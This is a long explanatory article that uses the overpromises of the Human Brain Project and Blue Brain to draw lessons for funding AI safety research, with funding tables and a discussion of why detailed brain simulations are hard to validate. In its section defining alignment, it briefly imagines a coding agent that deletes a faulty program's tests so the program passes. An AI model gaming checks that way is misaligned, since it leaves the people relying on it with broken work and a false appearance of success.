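# What overpromising neuroscience megaprojects teach about funding ambitious AI safety research

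## Which projects are being compared, and why?

Over the past two decades, governments have funded several very large attempts to simulate or map brains. The best known, the European Human Brain Project, ran from 2013 to 2023. It won funding partly by promising a computer simulation of a whole human brain, which it did not produce. Other projects from the same period had different aims and, in some cases, better results. Enough time has passed to compare what the projects' leaders said with what happened. The comparison is useful to anyone who proposes or funds AI safety research, meaning work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. That field now attracts money on a similar scale, for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

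### Neurons, connectomes and simulations

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends out a brief electrical pulse when it receives enough signals from other cells within a short time. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, which differ in strength and change in strength as an animal learns. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Even a pinhead-sized column of rat cortex (the brain's outer layer) has about 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses.

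A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system, at a stated level of detail. Scans of living people yield a coarse connectome, which shows the thick bundles of fibres running between brain regions. To make a detailed one, researchers cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice under an electron microscope and trace individual neurons and synapses from picture to picture.

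A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some of the activity of a brain or part of one. In a detailed simulation, modellers give every artificial neuron a shape, a set of equations for how its voltage changes, and a list of the neurons it connects to. Every fraction of a millisecond of simulated time, the computer updates the voltages, works out which neurons have fired, and passes their signals across the artificial synapses as input for the next step. Scientists can compare the resulting activity with recordings from real tissue. A connectome shows which cells connect but little about how each cell responds to its input, so modellers have to measure that or guess.

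### The brain projects

The Human Brain Project was a megaproject, meaning a research programme with one named goal, many institutions, a long term and a budget far above ordinary grants. It ran from 1 October 2013 to 30 September 2023. It was one of the first two Flagships, the ten-year research programmes that the European Commission announced at about €1 billion each. The École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university, coordinated more than 100 partner institutions in 19 countries. Under the original plan, the Commission would pay about half of the budget, and national, public and private bodies would cover the rest. The project ultimately spent about €600 million.

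Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, founded the Blue Brain Project in May 2005 to build a digital reconstruction of the mouse brain. He later conceived the larger Human Brain Project. The Swiss government was Blue Brain's main funder. By 2015 the Blue Brain team had simulated a piece of rat brain with about 30,000 neurons. The project closed in December 2024.

President Barack Obama announced the US BRAIN Initiative on 2 April 2013, proposing about $110 million for its first year through the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA. The agencies fund many separate projects, a large share of them aimed at better tools for recording brain activity, and the initiative has no single model or map to deliver. In 2014 a working group proposed developing the tools from 2016 to 2020 and using them from 2020 to 2025.

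Many groups work on mapping connectomes, and no central office directs them. In 1986 a team in Cambridge published the nearly complete wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons. In 2024 an international consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A mouse brain has roughly 500 times as many neurons as the fly's, and a human brain has more than 1,000 times as many as the mouse's.

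### AI safety research and its funders

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers automatically until the system performs well, so its engineers cannot tell how it will behave by reading its code. Much AI safety research responds to this problem.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent has met the scoring criterion, but the company still has a faulty program. Alignment researchers look for ways to train agents that would repair the program instead.

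Interpretability is the study of a trained model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. For example, a researcher might find a group of values inside a bank's loan-approval model that varies with the applicant's postcode. If she resets those values and the model's decisions change, she has good evidence that it relies on postcodes, even if its printed explanation doesn't mention them.

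Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification. Engineers can prove that a traffic-light controller never shows green to two crossing roads at once, whatever sequence of sensor readings it receives. The proof covers the controller's logic, but not a broken lamp or a driver who ignores a red light. AI systems pose a further difficulty because nobody has a formula for "causes no serious harm" that a proof could use as its specification.

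Companies, foundations and government bodies all fund AI safety research, and the foundations' money is the easiest to count. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant-making platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, gives estimates for 13 funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
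| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Eight smaller funders together | about $67 million | about $200 million |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are uncertain, because Manifund describes many entries as best guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not yet published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience when the bulletin appeared.

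More than half of the 2026 total comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. According to its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure differs from the table's because Manifund added up all the public grants of two funds, which cover a somewhat different range of work. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. For comparison, the European Union contributed €88 million to the entire Human Brain Project for the two years from April 2018.

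These totals exclude what AI companies spend on salaries and computing for their own safety researchers. The companies also support outside researchers, mostly in smaller amounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports one round of more than $5 million for 11 recipients from a fund that this industry body runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service. Manifund notes that the chipmaker Nvidia pledged much more in October 2026, promising computing time that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

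Government grants to outside researchers tend to be modest too. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project, normally paid monthly in arrears after researchers report on their milestones. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data study of the field's growth, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, though the surge in foundation giving since then may well have reversed the order. The same study counts about $268 million of venture investment in safety start-ups.

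In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he expects the AI fortunes now entering American philanthropy to add roughly $40 billion a year across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this is a modelled projection, which holds only if Anthropic and OpenAI go through with plans to list on the stock market. Stan also finds it awkward that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would rise and fall with those companies' market value.

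### What counts as overpromising

Overpromising means making a public claim with more confidence, or an earlier date, than the evidence supports at the time. A promise that came true by luck can therefore still be an overpromise, while a failed forecast isn't one if it was reasonable when made.

An invented example helps distinguish overpromising from similar behaviour. A laboratory has simulated 50 neurons from a snail and wants money to simulate the snail's whole brain, which has about 20,000. The director tells a ministry that the full simulation will be running in five years, although nobody has shown that the recording method works on more than a few hundred cells. The director is overpromising, even if he or she sincerely believes the claim.

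Now suppose the director asks for the same money to pursue the same goal, but puts the chance of success at one in ten and names a specific result that the project must produce by the end of the second year, or the approach will have failed. If the project fails, the ministry will have known the odds when it funded it.

In a case of honest error, by contrast, three independent laboratories have already made the method work on thousands of cells, and the director promises a five-year timeline based on their results. The director's confidence matches the available evidence, but it later turns out that a dye all three laboratories used had distorted their measurements.

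The director commits fraud if they have watched the method fail at 500 cells and hide the results from the ministry. Unlike fraud, overpromising does not require an intention to deceive, which is one reason it is much more common among respectable scientists. An accusation of overpromising therefore should not be taken as an accusation of lying.

Real cases are harder to sort, because some enthusiasts avoid looking for evidence that would disappoint them, which is somewhere between sincerity and deceit. Hindsight also makes a failed project's early documents read as more reckless than they may have seemed to a careful reader at the time. The best protection is to read what informed critics and supporters wrote before the outcome was known, and to judge a project chiefly by its original claim, meaning the results and deadlines stated in the documents that won its funding. Markram said publicly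 in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed, functional artificial human brain within ten years. But that was four years before the Human Brain Project started, and his remark doesn't show whether the funding documents committed the project to the same thing.

### Why compare brain projects with AI safety

Neuroscientists and AI safety researchers both ask for large sums to understand a complex system, and experts in both fields disagree about what would count as success. A simulated piece of cortex could reproduce the electrical rhythms of real tissue without helping scientists understand how an animal recognises a face. Some neuroscientists would call that a major achievement, while others would call it an expensive copy of something they still did not understand. An AI model could pass every safety test its developers devise and still behave badly in a situation they had not thought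 of. Researchers disagree about how much a partial explanation of how the model works should reassure anyone.

Funders of a brain simulation or an alignment programme are in a weak position because, unlike the backers of a bridge, they cannot see for themselves whether the project has worked. They have to rely on others to tell them, and the people best able to judge often work in the field that receives the money. If nobody has set the standard for success beforehand, the project's leaders can also pick a flattering one at the end.

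The question is practical in 2026 because money for AI safety is moving quickly. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations of proposals, and a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after a first conversation, it approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The foundation argues that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, so deciding slowly also carries a risk. This is a serious argument, and the brain projects had no such deadline. But a funder in a hurry has less time to investigate, so it becomes more important to know which kinds of promise have gone wrong before.

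The comparison rests on a handful of cases. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project shared a founder and a university, so they hardly count as independent observations, and the Human Brain Project is famous partly because it disappointed people. Such a sample can't show how often ambitious research programmes overpromise. It can show in detail how particular promises arose and what became of them, though some of those details may not carry over to AI. The funding figures already show one difference, since most AI safety money goes to separate organisations with their own goals, an arrangement closer to the BRAIN Initiative than to the Human Brain Project.

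## What did the Human Brain Project promise, and what did it deliver?

Between 2009 and 2015, the leaders of the Human Brain Project described its goal in several ways. The project completely failed to meet the boldest version of that goal but largely met the most modest one, so it matters who made each claim and in which document.

### The claims

Henry Markram was cautious at first. In 2006, a year after he founded Blue Brain, he predicted that the project would probably "outlive all of us", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. By 2009, when he made his ten-year prediction, he was far more confident. In his TEDGlobal talk that year, *A brain in a supercomputer*, he described his mission as building a "detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He made much the same promise for the Human Brain Project around the time it began, saying that it would be able to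 simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a 2023 report from *Nature*.

The project's organisers worded the documents they sent to the European Commission more carefully. In October 2010 the Human Brain Project entered the Flagship competition with a short proposal whose main goal was only to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". But in the same passage the organisers undertook to "completely solve the technological challenges" of simulating a brain down to its molecules. They planned to work up through rat, mouse, cat and monkey brains, and to build an exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion calculations per second. They expected the research to lead eventually to robots with "genuine intelligence" that could work as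 carers or butlers. They would judge the models by comparing their behaviour with experimental data, but they didn't specify how close the match had to be.

In the preparatory study that followed, the organisers wrote of combining everything known about the brain's molecules, cells and circuits in databases and computer models, according to CORDIS, the Commission's public record of the research it funds. By 2012, when they reported to the Commission, they were putting computing tools first. *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the Human Brain Project's closing report, quotes their goal from that year to "lay the technical foundations for a new model of ICT-based brain research" (ICT is information and communication technology). Engineers could meet that goal even if no one ever simulated a brain. Yet in the same year, Markram was still describing to the general public a single working model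 that would be accurate from the whole brain down to its molecules.

The organisers submitted the full proposal on 23 October 2012, and the Commission announced on 28 January 2013 that it had won, according to web3.lu's *Human Brain Project* (2013). *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review by five outside experts for the Commission, quotes the project's aim as building "an integrated ICT infrastructure" for worldwide research, and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The second half of that aim is vague, because a machine that learned or recognised faces as well as a person might count as emulating the brain's capabilities even if it simulated no cells. It also has no deadline beyond "ultimately".

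Other parts of the proposal were easier to check. In the project's own summary, reproduced in Ciencia en Canoa's *Human Brain Project* (2013), the organisers promised to open their computing platforms to outside researchers within thirty months. They also promised to spend a growing share of the budget on groups outside the original consortium, chosen through open competition.

According to CORDIS, the contract for the first phase committed the partners to building first versions of six platforms, for brain data, brain simulation, supercomputing, medical data, brain-inspired computing and robotics. It kept the hope of emulating the brain but set no date for it. Frégnac (2023), a neuroscientist who took part in the first phase, recalls in *Flagship Afterthoughts* that the contract ended up "quite different" from the proposal entered in the contest, with more emphasis on databases and supercomputers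 and less on basic brain science. He suspects that the negotiators wanted to satisfy the Commission's computing directorate, which was paying for most of the project, and to reduce pressure from opponents of animal experiments.

Frégnac dates this contract to 2012, before the Commission had picked a winner, so he may be comparing the 2010 proposal with the October 2012 one. The published wording changes most between those two. Either way, the organisers had made computing infrastructure their main commitment before the project received its first Flagship grant.

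The project still aimed to simulate the brain, however. In September 2015, a year after many neuroscientists had publicly protested against the project, slides for its funders, FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders* (2015), still listed a working simulation of the brain among its goals. The framework agreement that the partners signed with the Commission that autumn included "high-fidelity reconstructions of the mouse and human brains", according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *HBP FPA*. The CORDIS entry for the grant that began in 2016 still gave emulating the brain as the ultimate aim.

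In the project's last phase, which started in 2020, the partners had seven objectives, and none was to build a complete simulation of the brain. The closest, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, was to increase the capacity for modelling activity across the human brain network. Frégnac quotes a 2023 paper in which the project's scientists called a full replica of the brain "neither achievable" nor of clear practical use.

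In Technology Networks' *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, Markram defends his earlier predictions as "vision statements" and says that the grants for Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project set out the real scientific milestones. The contract's published objectives indeed didn't include a finished simulation of the human brain by 2023. But Markram was the project's founder and best-known advocate, and few members of the public would have checked his predictions against the grant agreement. According to Frégnac, most participants were convinced from the start that a full simulation was unlikely within ten years, so the ten-year claim was an overpromise even by their standards.

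The winning proposal and the contract promised working platforms soon and a machine with the brain's abilities at some unstated time. Those are the fairest original claims to hold the whole consortium to. Markram publicly promised the simulation within ten years, and that promise should be judged separately.

### The money

The project received much less than the planned €1 billion, though sources differ on how much the EU paid. Pipa and colleagues write that it received €607 million "in EU funding". According to Scientific American, €607 million was the total from all sources, and the EU paid €406 million of it.

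The individual grants show how much the EU paid. JPND, a European programme for research on neurodegenerative disease, lists €54 million for the first phase. The figures for the next three grants come from announcements made when the Commission signed each one: Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission*, and Forschungszentrum Jülich's *The Human Brain Project has entered its third phase* (2018) and *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020). The EU also paid half of a separate €50 million award for supercomputing tools and data storage.

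| Grant | Dates | EU money |
|---|---|---|
| First phase ("ramp-up") | October 2013 to March 2016 | €54 million |
| Second phase | April 2016 to March 2018 | €89 million |
| Third phase | April 2018 to March 2020 | €88 million |
| Last phase | April 2020 to September 2023 | €150 million |
| Supercomputing and storage | awarded January 2018 | €25 million |
| Total | | €406 million |

The sum matches the lower figure exactly. EBRAINS, which coordinated the project in its final years, also describes the €607 million as total funding "including partner contributions" on its *Human Brain Project* page. Pipa and colleagues seem to have mislabelled a correct figure.

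The EU paid roughly four-fifths of the half it was due to contribute. Most of the shortfall came from national, public and private bodies, which put in about €200 million, or two-fifths of their half.

According to Frégnac, the original billion-euro plan budgeted €70–80 million for administration, as much as for all of theoretical neuroscience. He says the project filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start, but he found no transparent account of what administration cost in the end.

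### The simulated brain

The project never simulated a whole human brain cell by cell. Its most detailed work covered single regions. For example, researchers used microscope images to build a model of CA1, a part of the hippocampus important for memory. The model had about 40 billion synapses and 5 million neurons, and a human brain has roughly 17,000 times as many neurons.

Researchers did run whole-brain simulations, but much coarser ones. They divide the brain into regions and use a small set of equations to describe the average activity of the neurons in each one. Brain scans show which regions have strong connections, and the modellers use this to set how strongly each region influences the others. One team used the method to compare waking and anaesthetised brains in mice, monkeys and humans. Pipa and colleagues point out that such models need far less computing power than cellular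 ones, which remain out of reach for most researchers.

These coarse models can be useful, but they contain no individual cells, so they can't fulfil the promise of a cellular simulation. Frégnac also objects on scientific grounds that averaging treats the differences between neurons as random noise, whereas he thinks those differences carry information the brain uses.

### The atlas and EBRAINS

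The project did much better with its atlas. The Multilevel Human Brain Atlas contains more than 200 maps of brain areas. To make them, researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and used the arrangement of cells to find the borders between areas. They combined data from several brains because these borders vary from person to person. A user can therefore look up a point in the brain and see how likely it is to belong to a given area.

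With the atlas, scientists identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They also combined the maps with data on gene activity to study a region involved in depression. The atlas includes scans of fibre bundles from 78 healthy people, but it doesn't trace the connections between individual neurons across the brain. The Flagship money contributed little to some of its material. The atlas's most detailed component, BigBrain, is a reconstruction of one brain. A team led by Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at the research centre in Jülich who later became the project's scientific research director, published it in the year the project began.

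The partners launched the six platforms in 2016, roughly meeting the thirty-month deadline. At first the platforms were "rather independent", as Amunts put it. During the last phase, teams linked them into a single service called EBRAINS, where a scientist can find data, build a model and run it on a supercomputer. RWTH Aachen's *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 3* describes the work plan for that phase, which was for EBRAINS to continue as a permanent European research infrastructure after the Flagship ended.

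According to Pipa and colleagues, EBRAINS offered more than 1,000 datasets and had about 8,500 returning users by the end of the project. These users found the service worth coming back to, but the figures don't measure how much of their research depended on it. Frégnac asks what fraction of Europe's neuroscience data ever reached the databases. He says the project set aside no significant money for converting older databases to a common format, which suggests the fraction may be small.

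In March 2023 the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep the platform running, but it reopened the call in June after negotiating with the project. The second attempt succeeded, and in January 2024 the Commission launched EBRAINS 2.0, a €38 million project to develop the platform's services until 2026. That is about €13 million a year, compared with an average of about €41 million a year in EU money for the Human Brain Project.

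EBRAINS has outlived the Flagship by three years and is still free to use, but its grant ends in 2026. To continue at the same scale, it needs either more EU money or the mix of private and national funding it would have relied on if the second bid had failed. The willingness of governments and users to pay for the platform will be a better measure of its value than the number of accounts.

### Chips and robots

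The project also supported two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. An ordinary computer moves numbers between a processor and a separate memory. In these machines, many small units behave like neurons and send one another brief pulses, which can save energy. SpiNNaker uses a very large number of simple digital processors, while BrainScaleS uses electronic circuits whose voltages imitate those of nerve cells. Both designs came out of earlier research. The Human Brain Project developed them into services that outside scientists could use and did preparatory work for a second generation.

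None of this emulates the brain's abilities, and the robot butlers of the 2010 proposal did not appear. The robotics results that Pipa and colleagues highlight include a simulated hand that learned to manipulate objects and a whiskered robot that researchers used to test models of perception. Frégnac agrees that the technology improved a great deal, but he thinks the main ideas behind brain-inspired computing have hardly changed.

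### Medicine and the EPINOV trial

In 2010 the organisers hoped to build realistic models of disorders such as Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and depression, and to test drugs on them. Teams later built coarse models of several brain disorders, but Pipa and colleagues still write mainly about the models' potential. The project's final report on CORDIS instead lists practical results, including electrical stimulation of the spinal cord that helps paralysed patients walk and a way to detect hidden consciousness in people in a coma. It also lists an implant that "can restore vision in the blind". That claim looks too strong, because the project's closing report describes the company apparently developing the implant as still "working to cure blindness".

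The best-tested medical application is a model for epilepsy surgery. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start, but finding that tissue is difficult. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, about 40% of these patients still have seizures after surgery, a figure that has barely improved in fifty years.

Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University, and his colleagues developed software called the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help plan epilepsy surgery. They start with a coarse model of the whole brain and use the patient's scans to set its regions and connections. They then adjust the model until its simulated seizures resemble recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain. The adjusted model shows which regions are most likely triggering the seizures, and the team can simulate an operation on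 it before the patient has surgery.

The early evidence came from patients who had already had surgery. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that in patients who still had seizures afterward, surgeons had left in place an average of about 41% of the regions the software flagged. The share was smaller in patients whose seizures had stopped. This difference would be expected if the software had found harmful tissue that the surgeons missed, but a study of past operations can't show that removing those regions would have helped.

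The EPINOV trial, which began in June 2019, is designed to answer that question. It has recruited 356 patients at 11 French hospitals. According to Veeva's *Improving Epilepsy Surgery Management and Prognosis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers randomly assign patients to two groups, and doctors can consult the software's results for only one. The trial isn't blinded, so doctors' and patients' expectations could influence how they judge the outcome.

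There is still no answer. Jirsa presented the first insights at a meeting on 9 December 2025, according to EBRAINS, and his colleague Huifang Wang described two individual patients. For one of them, the model indicated that removing less tissue could have stopped the seizures. That is encouraging, but nobody can repeat the operation to check. The organisers expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026, with the main analysis to follow. Even if the result is good, hospitals will have to wait for the company developing a commercial version to run further clinical tests of its own.

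If the software works, the Human Brain Project deserves only part of the credit, because researchers had begun developing the underlying simulation program, The Virtual Brain, in 2008. But Jirsa says he could not have used digital models this way without EBRAINS. Frégnac, who is critical of much of the project, calls the epilepsy work an impressive success.

### Was it good science?

Almost all of the project's defenders and critics agree that the atlas is good and that the work was fragmented. They disagree mainly about what a project of this size should have achieved.

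Amunts argues that scientists can't understand the brain without combining evidence from many levels, from molecules to whole regions, and that a project this large was bound to need time to learn how. Jirsa believes that researchers now have all the tools they need to build a true digital twin of a brain. Both held senior positions in the project, so one would expect them to see it favourably. John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative and had no such stake, thinks EBRAINS is a valuable tool. He also defends collecting data before anyone has a precise hypothesis, since "big science is not always about moonshots". His own programme was built around that idea, which may make him sympathetic.

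Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist in Göttingen, left the project after signing the 2014 protest letter. He thinks ten years of work should have produced a conceptual breakthrough, and he doesn't see one. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, blames a lack of priorities. He thinks the project pursued the vast goal of understanding the brain without a list of important but manageable questions.

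Frégnac makes the most detailed case. He credits the project with excellent atlases, impressive simulations and some 3,000 publications and reports, and thinks it was probably worth a try. But he says it never produced a theory connecting cells, circuits and whole-brain activity. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told *Nature*. He also worries about what the project called virtual experiments, in which researchers use a model to predict data they can't collect. If they base further predictions on those predictions, they may mistake the model's assumptions for facts about the brain.

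The complaint about fragmentation seems right, partly because Jirsa largely concedes it. Near the end of the project, he said that the robotics group still had "zero link" to the more clinical one. Wolf's standard is more debatable. A data platform can be useful without yielding a new theory, and the platforms were the most concrete item in the contract. But when the organisers asked for Flagship money in 2010, they promised to explain how genes and cells give rise to thought and behaviour, and they made little progress on that.

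It is harder to say whether the same money would have achieved more as ordinary grants. Many of the project's scientists had other funding, so some of their papers would have appeared anyway. Frégnac, writing in late 2023, notes that nobody had yet published a study of the project's economic return.

The table shows how the main claims stood in December 2026.

| Claim | Date and document | Result | Source |
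|---|---|---|---|
| Build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years | 2009, Markram's talk | Not achieved | Markram; Scientific American |
| Solve the technical challenges of simulating a brain down to its molecules | October 2010, first proposal | Not achieved | Human Brain Project; Frégnac |
| Lay the technical foundations for computer-based brain research | 2012, report to the Commission | Largely achieved through EBRAINS | Human Brain Project; Pipa and colleagues |
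| Open the platforms to outside researchers within thirty months | October 2012, winning proposal | Roughly on time, in 2016, but poorly connected | Ciencia en Canoa; Scientific American |
| Ultimately emulate the brain's computing abilities | 2012 proposal and 2013 contract | Not achieved; no deadline | CORDIS; Pipa and colleagues |
| Provide atlases and faithful reconstructions of mouse and human brains | 2015, framework agreement | Human atlas delivered; no cell-level reconstruction of a whole human brain | Barcelona Supercomputing Center; Pipa and colleagues |
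| Leave behind a lasting research infrastructure | 2020, plan for the last phase | EBRAINS still running; €38 million grant lasts until 2026 | RWTH Aachen; Pipa and colleagues |
| Turn the research into benefits for patients | 2020, objectives for the last phase | Some applications in use; EPINOV result pending | CORDIS; EBRAINS |

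## Why could nobody show that the brain simulation had succeeded or failed?

Markram's promise to simulate a human brain within ten years clearly failed, because no such simulation existed when the time was up. The smaller simulations his Blue Brain Project built are harder to judge. Their activity resembled that of real tissue, but neuroscientists never agreed on which features had to match, or how closely.

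### How Blue Brain built a piece of cortex

The project's best-known result is a digital reconstruction of 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, about the size of a coarse grain of sand. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modelled the area that handles touch from the hind leg in two-week-old rats. They worked in six steps:

1. **Record sample cells.** The team recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of living tissue. Of these, 2,052 stained well enough to classify by shape, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions.
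2. **Classify them.** The researchers sorted the neurons into 55 shapes and 11 patterns of electrical firing, which combine into 207 types.
3. **Fill the block.** They counted cells in real tissue to find out how many neurons each layer should hold. Then they placed about 31,000 model neurons in a virtual block, using the traced cells and slightly altered copies of them.
4. **Infer the connections by rule.** In the virtual block, branches of different neurons came close enough to connect at about 640 million points. An algorithm removed most of these, following rules drawn from experiments, such as how many synapses usually join two connected cells. About 37 million synapses remained.
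5. **Fit the electrical behaviour.** Neurons have ion channels, tiny pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. A search program adjusted the channels in each model neuron until it responded to injected current like a real cell of its type. The team then checked it with other patterns of current.
6. **Run the model.** A supercomputer simulated the whole block under different chemical conditions and with different incoming signals.

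Nobody had mapped all the synapses in this tissue, so the simulation's wiring is a statistical estimate and doesn't reproduce the wiring of any particular rat.

### What the model got right and what it left out

The team compared the model with many measurements they hadn't used to build it. The number and position of synapses agreed with experiments for every type of connection anyone had studied. The model also reproduced several findings from live animals, although the team hadn't designed it to. For example, some of its neurons fired in step with the neurons around them while others fired independently, as researchers had seen in real cortex.

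Two predictions led to new experiments. The reconstruction implied that earlier studies had counted too few neurons to account for the known number of synapses. The team then counted about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with 40,000 to 80,000 in the earlier studies. The model also predicted that a change in calcium levels would switch the tissue between synchronised and irregular firing, and the team confirmed this in brain slices. These are real successes, because either experiment could have contradicted the prediction.

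Markram and colleagues say they matched the experiments "without parameter tuning". However, the simulation reproduced the live-animal findings they examined only near the switch between synchronised and irregular firing, so the match depended on choosing a suitable calcium level. This is only one setting, and a biologically meaningful one, but it gave the researchers some freedom.

The model failed to reproduce the alternation between active and quiet periods seen in living cortex. The team suggested that missing connections to other brain areas or missing chemical signals might explain this. The model also left out blood vessels and the brain's supporting cells, and it couldn't learn because its synapses didn't undergo lasting changes. Researchers later filled some of these gaps. The model in *A multiscale electro-metabolic model of a rat neocortical circuit*, for instance, includes blood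 vessels and supporting cells called astrocytes.

No test showed whether the simulated block could function like real cortex, since it had no body and no task. The team sent in signals at two different places and checked whether single neurons responded differently to them. Many did when the places were 150 micrometres apart. But nobody had been able to do that experiment on real tissue, so the team had no real result to compare with the simulated one.

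### The distance to a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the modellers would have to scale up the 2015 reconstruction by a factor of

86,000,000,000 ÷ 31,000 ≈ 2.8 million.

If the number of synapses grew in proportion, there would be about 100 trillion. Even that is too low, because most of a neuron's synapses come from cells outside such a small block. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* explains that in later versions of the model, the researchers made up for the missing input by injecting random electrical noise into every cell.

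*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's next big step, a simulation of eight neighbouring areas of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. The model was about 140 times as large as its predecessor. If each took another decade, two more increases of that size would bring it close to the number of neurons in a human brain in the mid-2040s. Blue Brain's revised end date was 2050, according to *How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021).

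That calculation assumes the biological data will grow along with the model, which has not happened so far. The 2015 team had 1,009 traced neurons to copy from, and Isbister and colleagues had 1,017. They filled gaps with data from mice, adult rats and nearby areas of cortex. The gaps would be much wider for a human brain, because researchers can't measure many chemical processes inside the cells of a living person.

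Blue Brain closed in December 2024, before the final version of this model appeared. The mouse brain that the project had set out to reconstruct has roughly 70 million neurons, about 17 times as many as the model.

### Many settings, one result

Even a simulation that matched every available recording could be wrong about how the brain works, because many different combinations of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) can produce the same behaviour, a property called degeneracy.

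Suppose a neuron's membrane has two kinds of open channel. Their conductances, g₁ and g₂, measure how easily current flows through them. If an experimenter injects a steady current I, the voltage shifts by

V = I ÷ (g₁ + g₂).

The measurement gives only the sum of the conductances. A cell with conductances of 2 and 8 gives the same reading as a cell with 5 and 5. Blocking the first channel with a drug would distinguish the two cells, because the shift would grow by a quarter in the first and double in the second. A modeller with only the original reading could easily choose the wrong values and still match it perfectly.

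Detailed models of neurons have dozens of such parameters. *Degeneracy in the robust expression of spectral selectivity, subthreshold oscillations* varied 55 parameters in a model of one type of neuron and found 155 versions that matched ten properties of real cells. Across those versions, the values of each parameter spanned the entire range tested.

The same thing happens in whole circuits. Isbister and colleagues rewired their model to follow a newer map of how inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, connect to their targets in mouse cortex. They then adjusted the external input until the neurons again fired at the target rates. Both versions of the model matched those rates but responded differently to a simulated touch, so average firing rates alone could not show which wiring was more accurate.

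Some of Blue Brain's most striking results are weak evidence for the same reason. Waves of activity travelled across its simulated tissue, as they do in living brains, which encouraged the project's researchers. But Frégnac points out that other large models produce such waves whatever their level of biological detail. Jirsa (2021) writes in *Say What Was Not Said* that most theorists could predict them with pencil and paper. The waves therefore can't show that Blue Brain got the details right.

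In *The Beauty and the Beast*, Bernard (2021) recalls the same problem from his first research project, a computer model of the cerebellum. By adjusting its parameters, he "could make it behave as [he] wished".

### Marder's objections and Jirsa's reply

Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, heard Markram present his plan in 2012. She recalls in *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders* (2021) that she found the plan beautiful but thought it could not work.

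One of her objections was to building a model from averages, because the average of several working cells may not describe a working cell. For example, a neuron might work only if the densities of two channels multiply to 16. If one animal has densities of 2 and 8 and another has 8 and 2, both neurons work. The averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a model with those values fails. Bernard thinks the chance of building a working brain from measurements of different animals is close to zero.

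The 2015 paper partly answers this objection. The team kept much of the natural variation in neuron shapes and built separate versions of the block using the layer heights and cell densities of five individual rats. But it still pooled measurements from many animals to decide how common each cell type was and how the cells should connect.

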